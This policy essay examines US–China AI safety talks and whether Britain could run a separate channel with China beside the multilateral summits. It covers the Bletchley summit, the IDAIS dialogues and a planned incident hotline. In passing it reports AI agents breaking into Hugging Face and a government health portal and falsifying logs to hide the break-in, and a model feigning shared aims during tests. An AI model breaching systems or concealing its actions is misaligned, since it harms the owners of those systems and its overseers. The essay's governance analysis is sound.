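# US–China talks on AI safety, and whether a separate British channel could work beside a multilateral summit

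## The kinds of forum and what each is for

How to talk to China about AI safety became a practical question in 2023, when Britain set out to host the first international summit on the subject. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June, and it took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It brought together governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). China was one of the two leading developers of such models, so a summit without it would have left out a large part of the subject. Several allies were still uneasy about discussing security with China present, and one way around the dispute was for Britain to meet the Chinese separately.

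Washington and Beijing have since held AI talks of their own, let them lapse and revived them. It is still unclear whether a separate UK channel, meaning official talks on AI safety between Britain and China outside the summit, could work beside the summit. The answer depends largely on which danger the talks are meant to reduce, because different dangers call for different kinds of help from the other side.

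### Why one government might need the other

Loss of control means an AI system acting in ways its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop. In one case, nearly 700 agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which describes the break-in, adds that Australia later reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent. Had the portal been Chinese, its administrators would have seen an intrusion by an American system, and they might have struggled to tell whether it came from a runaway program or an intelligence service. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May 2026 that one side could misread a malfunction as a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter article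 *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A government can regulate its own laboratories, but it needs the other government to explain, and perhaps to shut down, an agent running on the other's territory.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, put misuse by non-state groups first among the dangers in May 2026, when he said the coming talks aimed to keep powerful models out of their hands. The International AI Safety Report (2026) gives some grounds for the concern. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, and criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Safeguards in one country do little if a comparable model is freely available from the other. This looks like the easiest risk to agree on in principle, since neither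 government gains when terrorists are better equipped, but the details may be harder. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, and Chinese companies publish many of those.

The risk of military escalation depends on what each side believes about the other's systems, so neither country can remove it by acting alone. An AI tool in a command system could speed up a crisis or introduce false information during one. The two presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on which uses to prohibit.

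### What each kind of forum can deliver

A government might hope for a shared description of the risk, a norm of conduct, a warning when something goes wrong, or verification (evidence that the other side is doing what it claims). No existing forum provides all four.

A multilateral summit, a meeting of many governments such as the series that began at Bletchley, is best at description. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report gives many governments a common text to argue from. Norms are harder because every government has to accept the wording. At the November 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI outright (EconoTimes, *Trump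 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, expected no treaties from the Indian summit of February 2026. He made the more modest claim that such events help governments to coordinate informally (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*), which is probably right. A summit is nearly useless for warnings because it meets about once a year and few governments would disclose a live security failure to dozens of delegations.

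The Bletchley series also has rival multilateral forums. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN Global Dialogue in July 2026 that was open to all 193 member states, and a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization whose founding agreement 29 countries signed the same month. A state that dislikes the guest list at one meeting can therefore put its effort into another.

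A bilateral channel is a standing arrangement for two governments to talk. Diplomats call it Track 1 when officials do the talking. Officials can commit their governments and discuss secrets they would never raise at a summit. A norm that starts with two countries can also spread. Sun suggests taking the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. The drawback is that officials bring their governments' other disputes into the talks. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side used part of the session to protest against US restrictions on its AI industry, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*.

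An incident channel has the narrower job of letting one government warn or question another about a dangerous event over an agreed line. The best-known precedent is the Washington–Moscow nuclear hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI version would need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents to their own government, an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably some technical staff. Without the domestic rules, a government may have nothing to send, because the company will know of the incident before any ministry does. There was no public sign that the channel Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 had got this far. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, found no starting date, no list of qualifying incidents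 and no account of what each side would share. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

Even a well-staffed line carries only what the sender chooses to send, so it does not amount to verification. The nearest thing on offer is an exchange of methods for testing models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which Bessent said he expected this from the talks. Such an exchange would be a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting what either state may own. Two governments that test in similar ways can understand each other's claims, though they still cannot check them. Many scientists want much more, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers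 call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) covers one such appeal from October. One obstacle is that China, in Cai's view, would accept reciprocal exchange on evaluation methods but refuse a passive place in a review system that Washington had designed alone.

### Talks without governments, or with half of one

Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, while Track 2 talks include only outside experts. Neither can bind a state. They are useful for trying out ideas that an official could not suggest without seeming to concede something.

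The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, part of a series that began in 2023, met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with AI, political trust and trade on the agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and American participants including the Asia Society, a non-profit. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump next week* (2026) describes a similar gathering in November, attended by Chinese agencies and universities and by Americans from the political parties, business and the strategic community. In practice, the officials in these Track 1.5 talks seem to be mostly Chinese, which limits how much of the discussion reaches anyone with authority in Washington.

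The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best documented Track 2 series on AI, though mainly by their organisers, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the Bletchley summit. Meetings followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025), and the organisers planned a fifth for early 2026. The signatories are mostly academics, but some have ties to government or AI developers, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic.

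The Beijing meeting produced the most concrete text. Its signatories proposed banning the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day they presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. Officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and the red lines are not binding, but they gave later meetings something to build on. The Venice statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes that developers demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines, and suggests making market access conditional on compliance. The Shanghai statement added a call for an international body to coordinate standards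 and verification. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in both Beijing and Shanghai but mentions no equivalent meeting with American officials, so here too access to government appears better on the Chinese side.

Smaller visits can focus on narrower questions. In April 2026 three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the risk of losing control of AI, and one of them presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of it. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, stress that they did not represent their government, but Kelly had served on the National Security Council staff and Beall at the Pentagon. People with that background know which ideas an official could use. Trump and Xi agreed to open official AI talks about two weeks after the visit, though no public evidence shows that it influenced their decision.

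### Who speaks for each government

The Treasury leads in Washington. Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with China, and an executive order of June 2026 put his department in charge, along with the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber-defence agency, of a scheme under which developers let the government see new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing power, as Tanner and colleagues point out, so Bessent could not use it to promise Beijing that an American company will hold a model back. The State Department runs diplomacy in general. Its head, Marco Rubio, sat beside Bessent at the Shenzhen meeting, and both men's departments had helped to draft the latest technology restrictions on China, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The government's AI testing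 institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has agreements with five large developers but only a consultative role in the new scheme. Its budget of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Authority in Beijing is more spread out, so a British official looking for a counterpart would find several. The foreign ministry announces agreements and speaks for them in public. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry's spokesman calls the American dialogue an important pathway while asking for the UN to have the central role. But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry disclosed a first AI exchange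 in September 2026, held as part of trade consultations. The finance ministry is the Treasury's usual counterpart in economic talks, and the science ministry oversees research policy. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, presents itself abroad as the equivalent of the Western testing institutes. It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks without a regulator's powers.

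Britain's prime minister since July 2026, Andy Burnham, will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced at the end of November. The technology department has also changed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke in October for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), although weeks later the AI Security Institute's website still named the old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Foreign Office manages relations with Beijing and would presumably have to run or approve any separate channel.

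The AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has the technical knowledge, and the autumn Budget gave it another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). But its access to new American models is insecure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reports that in 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute. Anthropic complied, and the White House relented in October only after Narayan lobbied it. Because the institute depends on American consent for its best information, it would have to be careful about what it told China.

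### Timeline, June 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Kind of forum |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sunak announces a British summit on AI safety | Multilateral |
| 31 October 2023 | First IDAIS statement, Ditchley Park | Track 2 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Multilateral |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS proposes red lines in Beijing | Track 2 |
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva | Track 1 |
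| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Multilateral |
| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS meets in Venice | Track 2 |
| November 2024 | US and Chinese presidents agree on human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Track 1 |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Multilateral |
| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS meets in Shanghai | Track 2 |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Multilateral |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing; both sides agree to an official AI dialogue | Track 1 |
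| 6–7 July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Multilateral |
| 25 August 2026 | Third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, Beijing | Track 1.5 |
| September 2026 | US and Chinese trade teams hold a first exchange on AI | Track 1 |
| 25 September 2026 | Xi's Washington visit ends with agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | Track 1 |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; the Chinese account promises more AI cooperation | Track 1 |
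| 30 November 2026 | Burnham proposes a "Manchester compact" on AI for the G20 summit of November 2027 | Multilateral |
| December 2026 | G20 summit due in Miami, with Trump and Xi expected | Multilateral |

People disagree about where, or whether, to hold talks with China. Some want China at the multilateral summit because they think rules for frontier AI mean little without one of its two main developers. Others want Britain to open its own channel, either to avoid a quarrel at the summit or because they think a middle power can say things that a rival cannot. A third group would leave the talks to Washington and Beijing, since American and Chinese companies build the models and the two countries' forces would meet in a crisis. Sceptics doubt that any such talks are worth holding for now.

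## Should China sit at the multilateral summit?

When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, he gave no hint that China would attend. In the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he stressed the role of "likeminded allies". The release presents the summit as building on work in the G7 (seven large industrial democracies), the OECD (a club of mostly rich market economies) and the Global Partnership on AI. China belongs to none of these. Downing Street told reporters that "like-minded countries" would come together, meaning allies and partners with similar political systems. Sunak's spokesman denied that this amounted to an alliance against China and Russia, according to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*.

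According to the same press release, the foreign secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. China is a permanent member of the Council, so ministers were preparing to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese diplomats in New York while describing their own summit in words that seemed to exclude China.

Two senior Conservative MPs objected within a day. Devlin (2023), in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, quotes Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee and wanted strict international rules like those for nuclear power, with every country involved from the start. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, also wanted common standards, and argued more practically that Britain needed to understand China's capabilities better. Sunak kept to his position on 4 July before the Liaison Committee, a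 panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Asked whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes China and Russia, he replied that an equivalent for AI was a long way off. He said that talking to like-minded countries was sensible "in the first instance" (LBC, *World 'a long way' from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, 2023), which left room for others to join later.

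By August the British government had changed its mind. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, citing Japanese and British government sources, reported that Britain was keen to invite China and that Tokyo had told London it would not support the idea. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarised the report. Japan thought it was too early to bring China into top-level discussions before the G7 had reached its own agreement. The G7 leaders had launched a project on generative AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, at their summit in May, and Japan hoped to lead it. Nikkei also mentioned alternative proposals for separate meetings, including a summit for G7 leaders only.

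Washington's view is harder to establish. China Daily's editorial of 17 September 2023, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation*, claims that American objections pushed London into offering China a presence "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines. China Daily is also a state newspaper, and the editorial offers no evidence for this. If American officials did object, they did not press the point far, because the US commerce secretary later shared a platform with the Chinese delegate.

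On 19 September, Britain invited China to the summit. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had just become the most senior British minister to visit China in five years, and he argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the technology's leading nations. The timing was awkward because news had recently broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* notes. On the day of the invitation, an MP tabled a question asking ministers how they thought it would affect national security (UK Parliament, 2023).

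Opposition inside Sunak's party grew as the summit approached. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote urging him to reconsider the invitation and to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy" (Chatham House, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, 2023). Sunak answered critics in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, saying that a serious strategy has to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China was right even if it was not easy (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said the same day that China had accepted but that he would wait to see who turned up (Global Times, 2023).

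### Who was in the room at Bletchley

China attended the summit. Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session on 1 November with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to American chip restrictions, which the US had tightened on 17 October (quoted in Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

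Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had a more substantial role that day, chairing one of the eight roundtables, on unpredictable leaps in what frontier models can do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the notes from his session, which officials went over with him before publication. They include a warning that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it proves dangerous. That is a fairly direct objection to the practice Wu had defended in the plenary, though the notes also list helping research as a benefit of open models. Chinese participation evidently did not stop people from raising points inconvenient for Beijing, at least in the smaller meetings.

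Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognises that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or problems of control, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies to address them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also supported an international research network that would complement "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration", so the text China signed leaves room for talks between two governments as well as larger meetings. It contains no deadlines or inspections and did not require any state to change its laws.

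Accounts of the following day, 2 November, conflict. The UK government's statement on testing new models, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the EU, plus ten AI companies, but not China. According to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, Wu did not appear at any public event that day, and when a journalist asked why China had been left out of the final day, Sunak avoided the question and a government spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before. He had been missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, The Japan Times reports.

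Both governments' accounts may be accurate. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes leaders and companies agreeing on 2 November to a plan for testing, and digital ministers committing to work on a scientific report. Wu could have sat with the ministers while the leaders met elsewhere. Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attended the closed final session with Sunak, the US vice-president Kamala Harris and company executives. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he recalls that they discussed how best to engage countries including China. It seems unlikely that they did so with Wu in the room, though no British official has publicly confirmed this reading.

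Cuéllar also writes that China signed the commitment on testing before release, but the official statement contradicts him. China agreed with the others about what the risks were and supported a report on the science. It did not join the arrangement for governments to examine actual models.

### What "separate" meant in 2023

The word "separate" covers several very different arrangements. A G7-only leaders' meeting would have let the allies settle a position without China. China could still have attended the larger summit, but the main participants might already have agreed among themselves. Global Times's summary of Nikkei's report specifies no other separate meeting and does not identify who proposed this one. The Japanese government is the obvious candidate because it wanted the G7 to agree first, but Nikkei also had British sources, so the idea could have come from either government.

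The host could invite China to only some sessions of the summit. This is close to what happened at Bletchley, where China took part openly on the first day and had, at most, an unannounced place on the second. The host gets a joint declaration and a private conversation among allies in the same two days. It also has to explain why China is excluded from some sessions, which Britain chose not to do.

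China would have had even less standing on the sidelines, where its delegates might have met other governments but would have had no share in writing the summit's conclusions. China Daily's editorial called it ludicrous for a Chinese delegation to attend only to await the decisions of like-minded countries. Side meetings can also serve the allies. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim expected smaller groups to meet around the summit, and thought this would partly make up for anything people were reluctant to say in front of Chinese officials.

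A British–Chinese forum would have let the two governments meet with their own agenda. There is no sign of a plan for one in the British government's announcements and speeches about the summit, or in Nikkei's report as Global Times relays it. The two governments did hold ordinary diplomatic meetings. Cleverly went to Beijing on 30 August, and Sunak met Premier Li Qiang at the G20 summit in Delhi on 10 September, where, by China Daily's account, Sunak spent considerable time on suspected interference in British democracy. Chatham House thought Britain would probably invite China into a new research body on AI, but that body was to be global.

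The only known proposal for a separate meeting in 2023 would have divided Britain's allies from the other countries, and would not have given Britain and China a place to talk. Supporters of a British channel therefore have to argue for it on its own merits, and cannot present it as a revival of a plan that London considered and dropped.

### The case for inviting China

Garfinkel and Heim give the most careful version of the argument from that summer, in their write-up of a workshop held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The workshop had no government involvement, and its speakers were kept anonymous. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks. The OECD, the G7 and meetings called by Washington would exclude China by default, and the UN might be too slow to make progress.

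They also argued that China would be more likely to follow rules it had helped to write. Chinese policy on advanced AI was still taking shape in 2023, and they expected it to become harder to change as Beijing published its own regulations and statements. If Britain waited until the second or third summit to invite China, Chinese officials would have little reason to adopt a finished Western framework. Fynn Heide, a participant who studied Chinese AI policy, believed the summit could influence Beijing for the better. Prominent Chinese academics had given some evidence of interest that spring by signing a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

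Both points rest on the worry that safety rules fail if a major developer stays outside them. Garfinkel and Heim expected export controls on chips to delay dangerous Chinese models but not prevent them. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, made the same case more bluntly in an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying that the world could not safely have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everybody else.

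Workshop attendees were not unanimous, and one thought China should stay away because its presence would make the summit less productive. According to the post, other governments and organisations might lose enthusiasm, participants might quarrel, and people might avoid certain topics. Drexel raised a different doubt after the event, saying that Chinese officials might be worried about advanced AI, or might see safety talks as a way to gain time for their own developers.

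Supporters of an invitation were largely right in their narrower predictions. No dispute prevented a joint text. Japan, which had opposed the invitation, sent a junior minister, and the list of participants in its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023) includes China without comment. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida joined the second day online, according to his office. Several other G7 leaders stayed away, but there is no evidence that China was the reason. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that both were wrong. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* also judged that he had withstood the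 controversy.

The claim about helping to write the rules is much harder to assess. Xi presented China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and one day after the US tightened its chip controls. Chatham House describes it as a call for cooperation that also opposed barriers and unilateral coercive measures, apparently with those controls in mind. When the allies moved on to testing, they did not publicly offer China a part in designing the tests. Bletchley shows that China will sign a general text it contributed to. Nobody tried offering it the same role in more demanding rules, so it is unknown whether it would accept them.

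### The case for agreeing among allies first

Japan objected to including China before the G7 countries had agreed on what they wanted from AI companies. Chinese diplomats could exploit their differences, or the whole group might settle for the little that everyone could accept. *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, published by Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, made a similar point and added that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions.

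Allies can agree first and invite China second, at least if the gap is short and the joint text is general. The usual objection is that early agreement among allies makes later agreement with China harder, for the reason GovAI's participants gave. But Japan got the order it wanted, and China still came to Bletchley. In a statement on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and told their ministers to consult governments beyond the G7. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley even expected the G7's principles and code to serve as a baseline for frontier developers, though it is not clear that Wu shared this expectation.

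Better timing would not have answered Truss's objection, which was that China had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, also criticised the invitation, as Zhang (2023) notes with some scorn in *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules*. The critics could cite the government's main foreign policy review, which called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a wave of breaches in 2021. Chatham House thought the invitation might therefore look contradictory, but noted that the review also left room for constructive relations in the interest of global public goods.

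Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that two powers can cooperate on a shared interest without changing their relationship. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile in 1968 when they agreed to stop nuclear weapons spreading to other states. This example counters the claim that different values rule out any agreement, but it doesn't show how often such agreements are possible. Drexel was much less hopeful that even narrow cooperation with China would stay free of the wider rivalry.

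The espionage argument is weaker than it sounds when applied to the whole summit. Camrose answered it by saying that the meeting concerned safety and not innovation, which Britain would share only with allies. This was good enough for the open sessions, where ministers and experts exchanged general views on risk. The government published a summary of them, so a spy would have learned little more by attending. But safety and innovation are harder to separate once officials discuss tests. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon shows which kinds of help matter most, and its results may reveal how capable an unreleased model is. The testing agreement refers to national security risks and to sharing results with other governments where this can be done securely. There were sound reasons to keep China out of the work on testing.

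Allies also speak less candidly with China in the room. People who are worried about Chinese theft of model designs, or about how far to rely on American companies, will not say so in front of Wu. The organisers can address this by holding some sessions without China, and Bletchley suggests that this can work. The allies reached their testing agreement there, and China kept its signature on the declaration. But Britain lost some credibility as a host, because for a day journalists reported a Chinese absence that the Chinese government then denied, and the British government would not explain what had happened. Announcing beforehand which sessions were open to whom would have avoided most of this, though it might also have given China a reason to stay away.

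### What China signed, and what it did not

China's agreement at Bletchley did not fully carry over to the later summits. Britain co-hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* said the summit would build on the Bletchley Declaration and discuss the capabilities of the most advanced models. The same ten countries and the EU that backed the 2023 testing statement also backed the Seoul Declaration, which came from the leaders' session. China did not sign it, or the broader statement that ministers issued the next day. At the leaders' session, Kishida said that Japan had set up its own AI safety institute and would work with partners on compatible ways to evaluate models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The allies who had met privately at Bletchley had become a standing group with its own institutes.

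Britain hosted the first summit, and Sunak defended China's inclusion. Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit in February 2025, China and dozens of other countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign, and Morningstar's *UK appears not to have signed leaders declaration at AI summit* reported that Britain appeared not to have signed either. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, stayed at home and sent his technology secretary. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned other governments against making deals on AI with "authoritarian regimes" and seemed to have China in mind.

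| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 statement on the Hiroshima AI Process | 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders | Not a member |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes |
| Support for a scientific report on frontier AI | 2 November 2023 | All countries attending | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | No |
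| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Dozens of countries, without the United States or Britain | Yes |
| Terms for the UN panel and dialogue | 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly, by consensus | Yes |

China has signed texts that are broad in subject and open to many countries. The texts without its signature come from small groups of American allies and deal mostly with frontier models. The allies did not offer China a place in the testing agreement, so this pattern doesn't prove that Beijing avoids commitments on safety. But it does suggest that including China in the summit would secure its signature on a description of the risks and little else. The subject of the summits has also drifted. Neither the "AI Action Summit" in Paris nor the "AI Impact Summit" in India in February 2026 kept the word "safety" in its title,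 and a government that mainly wants to discuss loss of control may no longer find these meetings the best place to do it.

The most durable thing China supported at Bletchley is probably the International AI Safety Report, which Sunak modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. The report describes evidence and does not make policy, so a government can take part without accepting anyone else's rules.

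The UN has since built wider versions of both the report and the summit. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the General Assembly adopted terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. It did so by consensus, so no member, including the United States, forced a vote. The panel gives every UN member a scientific body it can regard as its own, though its work overlaps somewhat with the report that came out of Bletchley. The dialogue, which first met in July 2026, avoids the dispute over invitations entirely.

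Beijing prefers the UN because Chinese diplomats have a seat there by right and can find more potential allies. Nobody can sideline them or exclude them from the second day. While Britain was inviting a few dozen governments to Bletchley, China was already discussing AI governance with developing and non-Western countries, as a commentary on the LSE's blog pointed out that week. Xi had chosen to present his initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, which centres on China's overseas infrastructure programme. Many of those countries want access to the technology at least as much as they want protection from it. A forum in which they are the majority will tend to spend more time on development and equal access than on tests for dangerous capabilities.

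The UN's broad membership appeals to China but limits what the dialogue can do about frontier models, because few members have companies that build them. Garfinkel and Heim's doubts about the UN's ability to make progress still seem reasonable. In 2023, Trager thought that summits could complement both the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing, and that it was good to have "multiple irons in the fire". Britain will face a similar question again if Burnham takes his Manchester compact to the G20 in November 2027. China is a G20 member, so whether to invite it won't be in dispute, but the hosts will still have to decide which conversations to hold with everyone present.

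## The case for a separate UK channel with China

In October 2024, almost a year after the Bletchley summit, Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for direct British–Chinese talks on AI safety. His paper, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, appeared on the day David Lammy, then foreign secretary, began a two-day visit to Beijing and Shanghai. Lammy had promised to overhaul relations with China, and the government was auditing them. Singer (2024) doubted that this rethink would affect human rights, Chinese investment in critical infrastructure or Chinese influence operations. He thought AI safety was more promising because neither country wants AI to help terrorists with biological weapons, or powerful models to deceive their developers. He cited OpenAI's o1, then a month old, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological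 threat and sometimes pretended during tests to share its developers' aims.

He also had to show that Beijing took such dangers seriously. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of control. That summer, the Communist Party's long-term plan, the Third Plenum decision, called for a body to regulate AI safety and tied the subject to national security. A study guide edited by Xi and three senior advisers repeated the link. This is decent evidence that China's leaders wanted their own officials to attend to the risks, but weaker evidence of what they would agree with foreigners. Chinese law also requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", a subject Singer would keep out of the talks.

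Singer took his proposals from a consensus statement by Chinese and Western scientists, evidently the one IDAIS had produced in Venice the month before. The two governments would agree on how their AI safety authorities could convene in an emergency, and on minimum preparations for each country. They would build a safety assurance framework to stop developers from building or releasing models above a certain level of risk. They would also pay for independent research into verification, so that outside auditors, for example, could check a developer's safety tests. Singer favoured these steps because they were unlikely to improve Chinese weapons or reveal what Western developers can do. He wanted British officials to screen any technical exchange for both risks, and thought they already had the expertise to do so.

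Britain could deliver the emergency contacts and research in Singer's plan more easily than the safety framework. The first two mainly need officials and money, but the framework needs authority over the companies that build frontier models. Britain has little, since the leading companies are American and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner. Before his statement on AI in November 2026, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on what their own research was showing. 10 Downing Street says he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation. But he could hardly promise Beijing that they would stop work on a dangerous model. For the framework, Britain could help draft rules and then try to persuade Washington.

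### Later proposals from London and Beijing

British ministers came closer to Singer's view in 2026, though they tended to mention the United States alongside China. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, wrote in a Chatham House essay that July that AI might become the greatest security challenge of the next decade. Her model was nuclear technology, which the world could use because the major powers had agreed on principles and safety commitments. They had done so only after Hiroshima, and she did not want to wait for an AI equivalent, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Hiroszima w świecie AI”. Dramatyczne ostrzeżenie ws. sztucznej inteligencji* adds that she wanted London to lead in building a consensus on safety standards with countries such as China and the United States. That aim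 involves several governments, and a British channel would be one way of working towards it.

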